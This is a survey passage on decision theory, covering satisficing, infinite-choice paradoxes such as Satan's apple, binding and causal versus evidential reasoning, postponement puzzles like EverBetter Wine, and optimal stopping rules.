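In the number-naming game, the agent still has to decide how high to set an absolute threshold. *Optimization and Beyond* calls this a familiar problem, because any threshold would be arbitrary. The problem is less serious when there is a ceiling, since the agent can make ε so small that she gives up almost nothing.

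What we consider good enough also tends to rise with our expectations, as Schmidtz observes. If every number the agent thinks of makes her expect more, her threshold will keep rising above the numbers she considers, and she will never name one.

The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a related objection to Slote, that someone who chooses moderate wealth because it is good enough has a reason to choose it but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote replies that we can choose rationally without having a reason to prefer one option to another. He recalls reading that Arthur Balfour, later Britain's prime minister, once spent twenty minutes trying to decide which of two staircases to take to a party. But Slote's reply works for the staircases only because they were equally good.

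Slote's better reply is that a moderate person has a reason not to choose great wealth, because it is much more than she needs. Many of us would take one free newspaper and leave the second, even if carrying both were no trouble, because we don't need two. A critic could accept this reason but say that it only breaks ties between equally good options, as it does with the newspapers. Slote finds that implausible because he thinks that if lack of need counts at all, it should sometimes outweigh a gain in well-being.

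Even if Slote is right, lack of need would justify stopping in the number-naming game only if it outweighed any gain, however large. Suppose an agent doesn't need more than 100 units, and this counts against taking more as heavily as a loss of 1,000 units would. She then has good reason to name 100 rather than 1,000, which would gain her only 900 more. But she should still prefer 2,000 to 100, because she would gain 1,900. If her lack of need did outweigh any gain, no larger number would be a better choice than 100, all things considered, and she would no longer face an endless series of better choices. Slote seems happy with this result. He says that a moderate person can believe he did the best thing he could, even though it didn't make him as well off as possible.

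### Preventing something better

In ethics, satisficing consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that every version of it permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. In Fehige's case of the starving people, suppose a machine is about to save a billion of them, and a man presses a button so that it saves only a thousand. If saving a thousand is good enough, then on this view he has done nothing wrong.

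*In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) offers a version meant to respect the intuitions behind this objection. A simple amendment would forbid anyone from making things worse than they would have been without his intervention. The man would then be forbidden to press the button. But if there is no machine and he has to say a number himself, the amendment lets him say "one thousand", and the same people go hungry.

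Bradley also asks satisficers to show that their view is needed to solve some problem. Cases where every option is beaten by another are a good candidate, because a theory that requires the best outcome permits no option in them. But this is a problem only for people who think some option must be permissible, which believers in true dilemmas deny.

A satisficer could also limit her claim. Tenenbaum distinguishes a general rule, which always lets people take what is good enough, from a restricted one, which lets them do so only in certain situations. If the restricted rule applied only when no option is best, it would never permit anyone to choose the worse ice cream or the lower of two offers.

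Oddly, though, the restricted rule can make a much worse option permissible when better ones are added. If the agent may name any number up to a billion, she must name a billion. If we remove the limit and set the threshold at 50, she may name 50. The satisficer can correctly reply that, without the limit, any number the agent names will be lower than another she could have named. But she could have named a number much higher than 50, so she still needs a good reason for setting the threshold there.

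### Is satisficing a disguised form of maximising?

*Optimization and Beyond* suggests in its opening discussion that a satisficer may also be optimising, because she chooses an option that no other option beats at being good enough. Suppose she is choosing a number, and any number from 50 upwards is good enough. We could score those numbers 1 and all smaller numbers 0. The numbers that score 1 are then tied for best, and she may choose any of them.

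We can redescribe almost any rule like this by giving a score of 1 to whatever it permits, so the redescription doesn't show that satisficing is just maximising. But it makes clear that the satisficer gets an answer by replacing utilities that rise for ever with a score that stops at 1. She still has to explain why she should care about this score when she could have more utility.

Another version of the objection is that people settle for less in one part of life so that their lives as a whole go better. Schmidtz thinks satisficing is rational only for this reason. For example, it isn't worth spending a week finding the best toothpaste, or even the best moment to stop looking for it. *We Are Optimizers* similarly uses satisficing to rebuild the case for optimising. But this explanation works only if settling for less serves a wider aim. There is no wider aim in the number-naming game, because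 the utilities already include everything the agent cares about.

Tucker answers the objection by defining satisficing more narrowly, so that a satisficer must aim at a limited amount of good purely for its own sake. If she habitually accepts what is good enough because doing so makes her life go best, she isn't satisficing. She also isn't satisficing if, like Adams's God, she wants as much good as possible but has a competing reason to take less. Tucker calls this "motivated submaximization". For example, she may choose what is best for her family even though another option would do more good overall.

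Two agents can therefore both name a billion for different reasons. One wants only a billion, while the other wants as much as possible but has to stop somewhere. Tucker thinks the second kind of choice is much easier to defend, and that most arguments for satisficing really support it. He counts James Dreier among the philosophers who defend something they call satisficing that isn't satisficing in Tucker's narrow sense. In *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, Kraay (2021) asks whether the second kind of choice also helps the religious arguments that started the dispute.

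The second agent still needs something like a threshold. Tucker tells her to choose a very high level of welfare, but whether a level counts as high depends on what we compare it with. If we measured utility in units a billion times larger, her billion would become 1, though her life would be the same.

### Enough singing and enough training

Tenenbaum defends satisficing without relying on moderation or on the limits of human reasoning. In one example, Mary wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than start training, and one second makes no real difference to her chances of being ready. But if she always sings for one more second, she will never train, and she would rather run the marathon than do all that extra singing.

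Tenenbaum argues that each of Mary's choices may be rational even when the whole series is not. Rationality must therefore permit her to stop singing before she wants to, but it doesn't specify exactly when, because her aims are vague. No particular second is the last one she can spare, or at least she can never know which it is, so she can't aim to sing for as long as possible while still leaving time to train. She succeeds if she sings enough and trains enough, and Tenenbaum argues that this would be true even of a perfectly rational agent with unlimited powers of calculation.

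Mary is satisficing at every level, since she isn't settling for less singing in order to maximise something else. Her case also suggests that a threshold can come from an agent's other goals. The marathon limits how much she can sing, and her love of singing limits how much she should train. The number-naming game has no such limit, because naming a larger number never interferes with anything else the agent wants.

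Mary's problem is closer to the tenant's. Tenenbaum acknowledges that her preferences aren't transitive. She prefers one second of singing to none, two seconds to one, and so on up to a plan with no training at all, but she prefers a plan with plenty of training to that one. Tenenbaum's standard permits some plans in this cycle and rules out others, so it is incompatible with the principle that any option better than a permissible one is also permissible. Under that principle, Mary could start from any permissible plan and add one second of singing at a time until it was permissible never to train. A critic might blame her preferences instead, since treating each second as making no difference resembles the sorites reasoning that Nebel suspected in the argument about pain.

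### What counts as a good enough flat?

The tenant can't set a threshold for how good a flat is overall, because no overall scores fit her ranking, but she can set separate limits for rent, size and commute. Suppose flat A costs £900 a month, measures 45 square metres and is 70 minutes from work. Flat B costs £1,100, measures 35 square metres and is 20 minutes away, and flat C costs £1,300, measures 60 square metres and is 45 minutes away. If she will accept any flat that costs up to £1,400 and is within 75 minutes of work, all three are good enough and she may take any of them. If she won't pay more than £800, none is good enough and satisficing doesn't help her choose.

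Between these extremes, she can use her limits to choose. If she won't pay more than £1,200 or travel for more than an hour, only B is good enough, and she should take it even though she ranks A above it. If she instead insists on at least 40 square metres for no more than £1,200, she should take A. These limits are easier to justify than a threshold in the number-naming game, because they can come from her salary or her working hours. But if she can't afford C or manage the journey from A, those flats were never real options, and B was the best she could have had.

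When all three flats are good enough, satisficing at least stops her from swapping for ever. She keeps the first one she is shown, and if the letting agent had started with a different one, she would have kept that instead.

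## How can a series of good choices end in disaster?

A tenant who keeps the first acceptable flat she sees has a reason to stop swapping. An agent with no such reason may end up with something much worse than an option that another one beats. Arntzenius and colleagues describe people who gain something at every step of an infinite series but have lost everything once all the steps are complete.

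In "Trumped", Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for good. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening after that. After n days in Hell, Trump is owed 2n days in Heaven, but he always accepts the next offer, so he never leaves Hell.

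In "Rouble trouble", a man pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for infinitely many offers of free money. The offers come at 12:00, 12:30, 12:45 and so on, approaching 1:00. Each time, the bank gives him ten roubles, numbered in order from 1 across all the offers, and he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. After n offers he has 9n roubles. But he burns rouble k at the kth offer, so every rouble is burned before 1:00 and he ends up with none.

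Arntzenius and colleagues think Trump makes the same mistake both times by never asking which later offers he will accept. If he is going to accept infinitely many of the bank's later offers, the first one gains him nothing, because he will have burnt all his roubles by 1:00 whether or not he accepts it. In "Trumped", he also needs to know what God does if he refuses. If a refusal ends the offers, he could plan to accept a thousand deals and then leave for Heaven, so his problem becomes when to stop waiting.

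### Satan's apple

In a harder puzzle from the same paper, the victim does think about her other choices. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lets Eve take whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden; otherwise there is no penalty. Either way, she eats what she has taken. Her first priority is to stay in the Garden, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

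Satan tells Eve to think about piece 1 on its own. If she takes only finitely many of the others, piece 1 gives her more apple and she can still stay in Eden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway, and piece 1 will be some consolation. Taking piece 1 is therefore better than refusing it, whatever she does about the rest. Decision theorists say that taking it dominates refusing it. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave Eden.

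Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes in the story. Piece 1 is half the apple and worth 1/2, piece 2 is a quarter and worth 1/4, and each later piece is half the size of the one before. Leaving Eden subtracts 10 units.

| Pieces Eve takes | Value of the apple she eats | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The first three | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| The first ten | About 0.999 | About 0.999 |
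| All of them | 1 | −9 |
| All except piece 1 | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| Every even-numbered piece | About 0.333 | About −9.667 |

Eve can improve on any of these choices by adding a piece she left out, but taking every piece leaves her nine units worse off than taking none.

Satan's argument depends on the apple being divided into infinitely many pieces. Suppose there were only ten pieces and Eve had to leave if she took all ten. Refusing the tenth piece would then save her if she had taken the other nine, so taking it wouldn't dominate refusing it. With infinitely many pieces, no single refusal can save her, because an infinite set with one member removed is still infinite.

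### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose first that Eve decides all at once which pieces to take. Satan argues that since taking piece 1 dominates refusing it, she must choose a set that includes piece 1. Arntzenius and colleagues explain why this sounds right with the example of dressing for a party. You have finitely many shoes, socks and trousers, and your green trousers look better than any of your others whatever you wear with them. You should then wear the green trousers. With finitely many outfits, at least one must be best, and it must include the green trousers because changing into them would improve any outfit with other trousers.

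This proof requires a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of pieces, as Satan's reasoning shows. Adding a missing piece always improves a set, so a best set would have to include every piece. But the set of all the pieces is worse than the empty set, so no set is best. Satan has shown that Eve can improve on any choice short of the whole apple by adding a piece, but he hasn't shown that she should take the whole apple.

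Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that when there are infinitely many options, rationality doesn't require an agent to take the dominant option in each part of a larger choice. Eve should instead compare whole sets of pieces and pick one whose outcome she wants. As with the choice of a lifespan, they can only rank the sets for her, though they suggest she might aim for some very large finite number of pieces. In Meacham's version she needn't take many, because her utility has a ceiling of 1 and ten pieces bring her within 0.001 of it.

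Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, offers a condition under which maximising one decision at a time would be safe. Each decision must be between finitely many bets fixed in advance, the bets must be independent of all other decisions and events, and the overall outcome must be the sum of the separate ones. Satan's apple doesn't meet this condition, because the penalty depends on how many pieces Eve takes in total. Pruss admits that the principle is complicated enough to seem ad hoc, and that another paradox, involving unbounded expected utility, is a counterexample.

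### Taking the pieces one at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the pieces in order, faster and faster, so that Eve has decided about all of them within an hour. Arntzenius and colleagues say that what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself and on how she expects each choice to affect the later ones.

If she can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, with no chance to reconsider. This is like choosing the whole set at once. There is no best plan, but many plans keep her in Eden with nearly all the apple.

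Meacham points out that binding here has to mean having an extra option that takes Eve directly to the outcome of a plan. Willpower alone wouldn't help an Eve who follows standard decision theory. If the theory prescribed every step of a plan, she would carry it out anyway. She couldn't carry out a plan that required her to refuse a piece the theory required her to take and still be following the theory.

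Even if she cannot bind herself, her present choice may influence her later ones. Suppose she is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest. Taking it would then lead to −9 and refusing it to 0, so she should refuse. Satan's argument fails here because it assumes that her later choices are fixed, when they depend on what she does now.

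The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that this influence must be extremely reliable. Suppose that after refusing piece 1, Eve has an independent chance of one in ten million of lapsing and taking each later piece. She has about a 63 per cent chance of lapsing at least once over the next ten million pieces, and more than a 99.99 per cent chance over the next hundred million. Because there are infinitely many pieces, with probability 1 she lapses infinitely often and has to leave. A commitment fails in the same way if she has a tiny, constant chance of breaking it at each piece. But a commitment that grew stronger fast enough would still work. If her chance of lapsing halved with each piece, the chance that she would ever lapse would be at most one in five million.

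The hardest case is when Eve is always certain that her present choice doesn't influence the others. She can then treat the others as fixed, and Satan's argument applies to each piece in turn. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled. Even if she declares at the start that she'll stop after a million pieces, she can still take the next one when Satan offers it, and she has a compelling reason to, because it will give her a little more apple whatever she does afterwards.

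### A row of advisers

To make this conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite row of advisers who care only about her. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece, and they all decide at the same moment. Adviser 37 knows that he can't influence the others. We can even imagine that the others have all decided and are waiting for him. If finitely many of them have taken their pieces, taking piece 37 gives Eve an extra piece without harming her. If infinitely many have, he can't save her, and she may as well have the piece. He should therefore take it, and so should every other adviser.

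This reasoning belongs to causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good an outcome the agent would expect if she learned that she had done it. If adviser 37 thinks the other advisers are very similar to him, his refusal would be evidence that they have refused too. Suppose he is certain that they will all do whatever he does. He then expects Eve's utility to be −9 if he takes his piece and 0 if he refuses it, so an evidential decision theorist would refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject this reason for refusing because his refusal doesn't make anyone else refuse.

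The evidential answer keeps Eve in Eden, though in this example she gets no apple. It also depends on her choices being evidence for one another. In Meacham's version, Eve believes that each choice is no evidence about the others, and evidential decision theory then leads her to take every piece too. That is a strange belief for one person to hold, since taking one piece is normally good evidence that she will take the next for the same reasons. The belief is more plausible about advisers who are strangers to one another.

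Arntzenius and colleagues reject the natural response that each of Eve's choices is rational but the series is not. They argue that people only face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole series would have no power to motivate them, and that an agent whose every choice is rational cannot be faulted. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a general position of this kind, Time-Slice Rationality, which holds that every basic requirement of rationality concerns how an agent should be at a single time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* finds compelling reasons both for and against it. Someone who trades a banana for an apple and then trades back seems to have done something silly, though it is hard to say which trade was silly.

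Arntzenius and colleagues test their position on Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think he was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start that made him likely to keep saying "1", but did nothing irrational if he couldn't. Fred needs much less self-control than Eve, because the kind of repeated small lapses that ruin her would win him the prize. Since he doesn't mind what he says on any occasion, he could toss a coin each time.

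### Is the inability to bind a good excuse?

Arntzenius and colleagues regard Eve's expulsion as a punishment for her inability to bind herself, and they don't consider that inability a failure of rationality. Meacham turns this into a general principle that if a theory of choice has an unwelcome result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed that this principle captures their view.

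Meacham shows that this principle would also affect an older dispute. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box, which always contains a thousand dollars. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice can't change what is in them, and usually gets a thousand dollars. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box and usually gets a million. She can then argue that the causal theorist's smaller winnings count against causal decision theory.

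Causal theorists can reply with a case from Arntzenius in which the evidential theorist does worse. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. The evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if you will win and loses less if you will lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. The causal theorist ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

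But an evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so under Meacham's principle her losses don't count against her theory. Binding doesn't help the causal theorist in the same way, since the predictor in Newcomb's problem may have filled the boxes before she was born. By excusing Eve, Arntzenius and colleagues would give up one of the better defences of their own theory.

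The principle would also excuse some very odd behaviour. A man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, with five hours left before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Death is waiting in one of the cities, almost certainly the one the man will enter. As he walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, so causal decision theory tells him to turn round. The same happens as he walks towards Damascus. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would have picked a city and gone straight there, so the principle would excuse his wandering, but Meacham counts it against the theory.

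Meacham's main objection is that giving Eve the power to bind herself changes the problem she faces. The fact that the theory would have served her well in another situation doesn't excuse its advice in this one. Omniscience would help her too, but we can still criticise a theory that gives bad advice to people who lack it. Meacham would accept the excuse if no rule could do better without binding, but some rules can. Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent compares strategies that cover every decision she might face, picks the one with the highest expected utility by her initial beliefs and values, and does what it prescribes now, which is in effect what she would have bound herself to do.

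Eve has no best strategy, so she needs a threshold here too. When there is a ceiling, Meacham permits any ε-optimal choice. If ε is 0.001, Eve may follow any strategy of taking the first n pieces and then stopping, if n is at least 10. But this doesn't require her to stop at any particular piece. She may take piece 11 because stopping at 20 is acceptable, and piece 21 because stopping at 30 is acceptable. If she keeps changing strategies, she can take the whole apple without ever making a forbidden choice. Meacham acknowledges that cohesive theories permit her to stop but don't require it. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed stricter rules that require her to stop if she has already planned to.

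These rules also have drawbacks. When Eve reaches her stopping point, she must be willing to turn down a piece that would make her better off whatever she did next. Meacham also mentions a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Under the evidential form of cohesive theory, you should take only the first box, even if you can see that it is empty and that the other holds a thousand dollars. Under the same theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar she likes, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects that she would drink.

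### A jump at infinity

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), Bartha, Barker and Hájek call the feature that such puzzles share a discontinuity at infinity. As Eve takes more and more pieces, her choices approach taking the whole apple and her utility approaches 1, but the utility of taking the whole apple is −9. The number-naming game has no such discontinuity, because there is no infinite number for the agent to end up naming.

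They also give a version in which Eve's first refusal ends the offers and she keeps the pieces she has. Here she can't ignore what she will do later, because refusing now would guarantee that she stays in Eden. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, reports that even a cautious rule about whole plans still leads her to disaster. The rule forbids a choice only if some plan without it is better than every plan that includes it. If she refuses piece 8, she ends up with seven pieces. Taking piece 8 and refusing piece 9 would give her eight, so the rule forbids her to refuse piece 8. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so the rule never allows her to refuse.

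Eve might escape by eating slowly, because at one piece a day she would never have eaten infinitely many. Rubio uses another case from Bartha and colleagues to show that going slowly isn't a general solution. St Peter lets you choose how many days to spend in heaven, but you must first record them in hell, making one mark for each day in an endless notebook. However slowly you write, you never leave hell if you always add another mark.

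Bartha and colleagues compare Eve's situation to having intransitive preferences. Her preferences are transitive, since every set of pieces has a fixed utility. But if she starts with nothing and makes one improvement after another, she ends up with an outcome worse than nothing, much as the tenant does when she keeps paying to swap flats. Someone could exploit Eve in a similar way. Suppose he charges her a tenth of what each piece is worth to her. Every piece is still worth buying, and the fees total 0.1. Once she has the whole apple, she will gladly pay him 1 more unit to undo all the trades and let her back into Eden. She then has no apple, just as when she started, but is 1.1 units poorer.

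If anyone who can lose money like this must have irrational preferences, then Eve is irrational merely for liking apples and liking Eden more. Bartha and colleagues conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid unless her problem has a solution. Without those arguments, critics of cyclic preferences would lose their best-known objection.

Besides binding, they consider letting Eve revise her predictions about herself as she deliberates. In the version where a refusal ends the offers, she should take a piece if she expects to stop soon afterwards, and refuse it if she expects to keep taking pieces to the end. At piece 10, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing to the end means an average loss of 0.01, which is more than piece 10 and all the later pieces are worth together. So the more likely she thinks she is to continue to the end, the more reason she has to stop, and thinking about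 this should change her prediction.

This process settles only if Eve is completely certain about each piece, either that she will take it or that she will refuse it. Suppose she thinks there is a constant chance, however small, that she will refuse each piece. Then she is sure to stop somewhere, so taking the next piece is safe. That is true at every piece, so she becomes less inclined to refuse any of them. But if her chances of refusing shrink fast enough, she must eventually reach a piece after which she is almost certain to take all the rest. She should then refuse, and she becomes more inclined to. Under the updating rule that Bartha and colleagues use, a probability of 0 or 1 never changes, so she can be certain of stopping at piece 101 even though taking it would be better. Deliberating wouldn't change that prediction, but it wouldn't give her a reason for it either.

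### Is the fault in the menu or in Eve?

Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, calls it an "overreaction" to give up money-pump arguments because of Satan's apple, and argues that the fault depends on how Satan arranges the expulsion. Suppose first that Eve stays in Eden until 1:00 and then vanishes from it if she has accepted every offer. Because the change is sudden, the outcomes where she has more and more apple in Eden don't approach the outcome where she has the whole apple outside it. They don't approach any other outcome on the menu either, so the menu isn't compact. Kowalczyk attributes the problem to the menu and suggests that Eve may face a rational dilemma, where no choice is permissible.

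In the other arrangement, each piece Eve takes shortens her time in Eden. If she takes half the apple, she must leave by 1:30 instead of staying for ever. If she takes another quarter, she must leave by 1:15, and so on. Here the outcomes do approach having the whole apple and leaving at 1:00. Eve gives up time in Eden for thinner and thinner slices of apple, yet she would also give up almost the whole apple to stay a moment longer. Kowalczyk thinks these preferences are so extreme that Eve herself is now to blame for where they lead.

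This seems right about the second arrangement, where accepting the first offer already means giving up eternity in Eden for half an apple. But the original puzzle is more like the first arrangement. There, Kowalczyk defends the money pump by accepting that an agent with reasonable preferences may have no rational choice, but Arntzenius and colleagues think the agent has a rational choice at every step and that those choices ruin her.

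Bales's *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* defends causal decision theory by asking what an argument from bad outcomes would need to succeed. One difficulty is that every series of choices Eve could make is worse than some other series. If that made a series irrational, taking a million pieces and stopping would be irrational too, so her expulsion wouldn't show anything special about causal decision theory. A critic could answer that only the greedy series leaves her worse off than when she started. Bales sees no reason to treat the starting point as special and suspects a bias towards the status quo. But the critic could instead measure how far each series falls below Eve's ceiling of 1. A million pieces leave her a negligible distance below it, while the whole apple leaves her ten units below it.

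### When nobody can get every choice right

Eve can do what causal decision theory requires at every step, even though the result is disastrous. Bacon (2011), in *A paradox for supertask decision makers*, describes a different problem for agents performing a supertask, which is an infinite series of actions completed in a finite time. Bacon shows that such an agent may be able to respond rationally to any one choice in the series but not to all of them, although the choices are independent.

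One of Bacon's puzzles uses a rule modelled on a paradox by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, and a simple game shows how such a rule can work. An agent may press a button at 1:00, 12:30, 12:15, 12:07:30, and so on back towards noon, so there is no first opportunity. Each time, she wins a prize by pressing the button if she has never pressed it before, and by leaving it alone if she has. She always remembers what she has done, so each time she knows how to win and is free to do it.

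Yet she can't win every time. Suppose she did, and that she pressed the button at some point, say 12:30. To win then, she must never have pressed it before. But then she hadn't pressed it before 12:15 either, so she lost at 12:15 by not pressing it. The same reasoning applies to any other time she might have pressed it, so if she always wins, she never presses it. But if she never presses it, she loses every time, because pressing it would always have won her a prize.

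She can win on any finite number of occasions by pressing the button once, at the earliest of them. Her duties therefore resemble the duties to name a number greater than 7, a number greater than 8 and so on, since she can meet any finite number of them but not all of them. If the game had a first opportunity, she could win every time by pressing the button once, at that opportunity. Satan's apple does have a first piece, so Bacon's result doesn't show that Eve must choose irrationally somewhere.

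This makes it harder to assess agents purely one choice at a time, as Arntzenius and colleagues do. In the button game, the agent always fails somewhere, although she could have avoided each failure when it came. Bacon's puzzles suggest that rationality can require something of her at each point in a series without requiring her to do it at all of them. On that view, we need not call her irrational for falling short of a standard that nobody can meet.

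## When should an agent stop waiting for something better?

Eve loses her place in Eden by taking too much. An agent can also end up with nothing if something better is always on its way and she keeps waiting for it.

The best-known example is Pollock's EverBetter Wine. Schmidtz describes an immortal owner who always does better to keep the bottle for another day. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes Pollock's 1983 description, which contrasts EverBetter Wine with ordinary fine wine that improves for a while and then goes bad.

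In 1995 the philosopher Landesman asked when to terminate a charitable trust. In Vallentyne's summary, postponing the gains makes greater gains possible, so no choice is best. Suppose the trust's money grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation and the cost of helping one person stays the same. The number of people it can help then doubles about every 14 years, and whenever the trustees spend the money, they could have helped more by waiting. Arntzenius and colleagues cite Landesman's problem as a "realistic variant" of puzzles like Pollock's. The same reasoning can keep a society from ever consuming if it always gains by saving for longer first, or a program from ever acting if it always gains by improving itself first.

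According to the Aspen Institute, only 8 to 10 per cent of foundations decide to close. The others can still avoid Landesman's puzzle, because a foundation can make grants every year without ever closing. The puzzle is hardest for trustees who help nobody until they spend everything.

Vallentyne describes a version without wine or money. At time 1, an agent can produce one unit of value, after which nobody will produce any more, or she can postpone. At time 2 she can produce two units or postpone, at time 3 three units, and so on. These numbers already account for any loss caused by the delay. If she must always do what leads to the most value, she must postpone every time, and she never produces anything. Allowing her to fall slightly short of the most value doesn't help. The amount she could produce grows without end from one date to the next, even though she never has more than two options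 at once.

### Permission to postpone

A satisficer may stop once she can produce enough, but she may also postpone for ever without once doing anything forbidden. If 50 units are good enough, she may produce them at time 50. Vallentyne points out that she may also postpone then, since more than 50 units are still within her reach, and the same is true at every later time. A threshold at least ruled out the bad outcomes in the number-naming game, but here it permits every step towards the worst outcome.

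Vallentyne proposes judging whole strategies, which he thinks is probably the only remedy. The agent can plan to produce value at time 1, at time 2 and so on, or never. If 50 units are good enough, every strategy of producing value at time 50 or later is permissible, but never producing it is not.

A drawback of this remedy is that whether an act is permissible no longer depends directly on its own consequences. Suppose the agent has reached time 49 and knows that if she postpones now, she will go on postponing forever. Stopping now would then produce 49 units more than postponing, but she is not permitted to stop, because the strategy of stopping at time 49 falls one unit short. Consequentialists will find this hard to accept, as will Arntzenius and colleagues, who deny that rules about whole series of choices can motivate anyone.

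The remedy also has a problem that Meacham found in the case of Eve. At time 50, the agent can switch to the equally permissible strategy of stopping at time 60, and at time 60 she can switch again. If she keeps switching, she never produces anything, although she always has a permissible strategy. The problem is worse if, as Vallentyne allows, a new agent replaces each one who dies, because the first agent can adopt the strategy of stopping at time 1,000 but someone else will have to carry it out.

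Pollock later favoured plans over single acts for a different reason. In *Against Optimality*, he imagines a robot that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once may be the best single trip, even though it risks damaging the springs, but two trips would be better. The robot will find the two-trip solution only if it compares plans instead of single trips.

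Plans bring back the original problem, though, because an agent can nearly always extend them. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering it to the second office and then recharging the battery is better than just delivering it to the first, but delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still. Pollock concludes that there is usually no best plan. The robot should instead merge all the plans it has adopted into one master plan and keep looking for changes that raise its expected value. In *Plans And Decisions* (2005), he accepts that decision-making then never ends.

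This suits a robot that acts while it plans, but not the owner of the wine. Her master plan improves when she decides to drink the bottle next week, and again when she puts it off for a month. If she always finds another improvement before the date arrives, she never opens the bottle.

### When a best stopping rule exists

Mathematicians study when to stop waiting for something better in the theory of optimal stopping. The theory grew out of the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on how many observations to make before accepting a hypothesis. Chow, Robbins and Siegmund summarised the later theory in their 1971 book *Great Expectations*.

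*Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook by Thomas Ferguson, defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations and a set of rewards. The observations might be offers for a house, and the agent knows their probabilities. There is a reward for stopping at each point and another for never stopping. In Vallentyne's puzzle, nothing is random. The rewards for stopping are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the reward for never stopping is 0.

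Two conditions together guarantee that a best stopping rule exists:

1. The expected value of the highest reward is finite. The highest reward is what someone who could see the whole sequence in advance would take.
2. Waiting for ever is worth at least as much as the limit of the rewards. (If the rewards rise and fall without settling, the condition refers to the highest level that they keep coming back to.)

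When both conditions hold, the agent does best by stopping as soon as the reward on offer is at least as high as the most she can expect from continuing. Vallentyne's puzzle violates both, since the rewards have no highest value and waiting forever is worth nothing. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. *Undiscounted optimal stopping with unbounded rewards* (2016) replaces the first condition with a weaker one for the problems it studies.

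A sequence can violate the second condition alone. Suppose the reward for stopping at step n is n/(n + 1) and the reward for never stopping is 0. No reward exceeds 1, so the first condition holds. The second fails because the rewards for stopping approach 1, but an agent who never stops receives nothing. Stopping at any step is worse than stopping at the next, so no rule is best. If the reward for never stopping were 1, the second condition would hold and never stopping would be the best rule.

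A coin game violates only the first condition. After n heads in a row, the agent can stop and take 2ⁿ × n/(n + 1) units, but the first tail ends the game and leaves her with nothing.

| Flips she plans to make | Reward if all are heads | Chance of getting it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1 in 4 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 8 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 460.8 | 1 in 512 | 0.9 |
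| No limit | None | 0 | 0 |

After n heads, one more flip has an even chance of raising the reward to 2ⁿ⁺¹ × (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it is worth 2ⁿ × (n + 1)/(n + 2) on average. This is always more than she already has, so if she only compares stopping now with flipping once more, she will keep flipping and is certain to lose everything, as in the earlier game where heads tripled the stake.

The second condition holds here, because once a tail has come up every later reward is 0, and so is the reward for never stopping. The first condition fails. Suppose someone can foresee the flips and so stops just before the first tail. She gets exactly n heads with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each possible n adds n/(2(n + 1)) to her expected reward. Each of these amounts is at least 1/4 from n = 1 onwards, so their sum over all n is infinite.

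Before the first flip, the plans in this game have expected rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the same values as the stopping points in the previous example. But an agent who settles for an ε-optimal plan will fare very differently in the two cases. If ε is 0.01, she can wait until step 99 in the previous example and be sure of 0.99. In the coin game, a plan to flip 99 times also has an expected reward of 0.99, but it will pay off about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

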